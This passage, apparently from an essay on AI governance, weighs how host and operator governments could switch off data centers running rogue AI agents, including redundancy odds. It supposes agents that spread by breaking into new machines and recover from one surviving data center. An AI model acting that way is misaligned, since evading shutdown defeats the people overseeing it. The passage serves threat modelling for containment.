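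More host governments therefore help if the harm depends on how much computing power the agents have left. Agents that only sent spam, for example, would be far less dangerous with a tenth of their former capacity. But more host governments hurt if a few surviving copies are enough to restart the problem, since agents that could break into new machines on their own might recover from a single data center.

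One host government cannot stand in for another, since the French government, for example, has no authority over a machine in Delhi. The most useful overlap is between the host government and the operator's home government, because either can have the same machine switched off. If each independently has a 95% chance of acting, the chance that at least one does is 99.75%. An American-run data center in Delhi has this backup, but one run by an Indian company usually does not. The overlap also means that either government could shut the data center down by mistake, which is one reason India might prefer data centers run by Indian companies.
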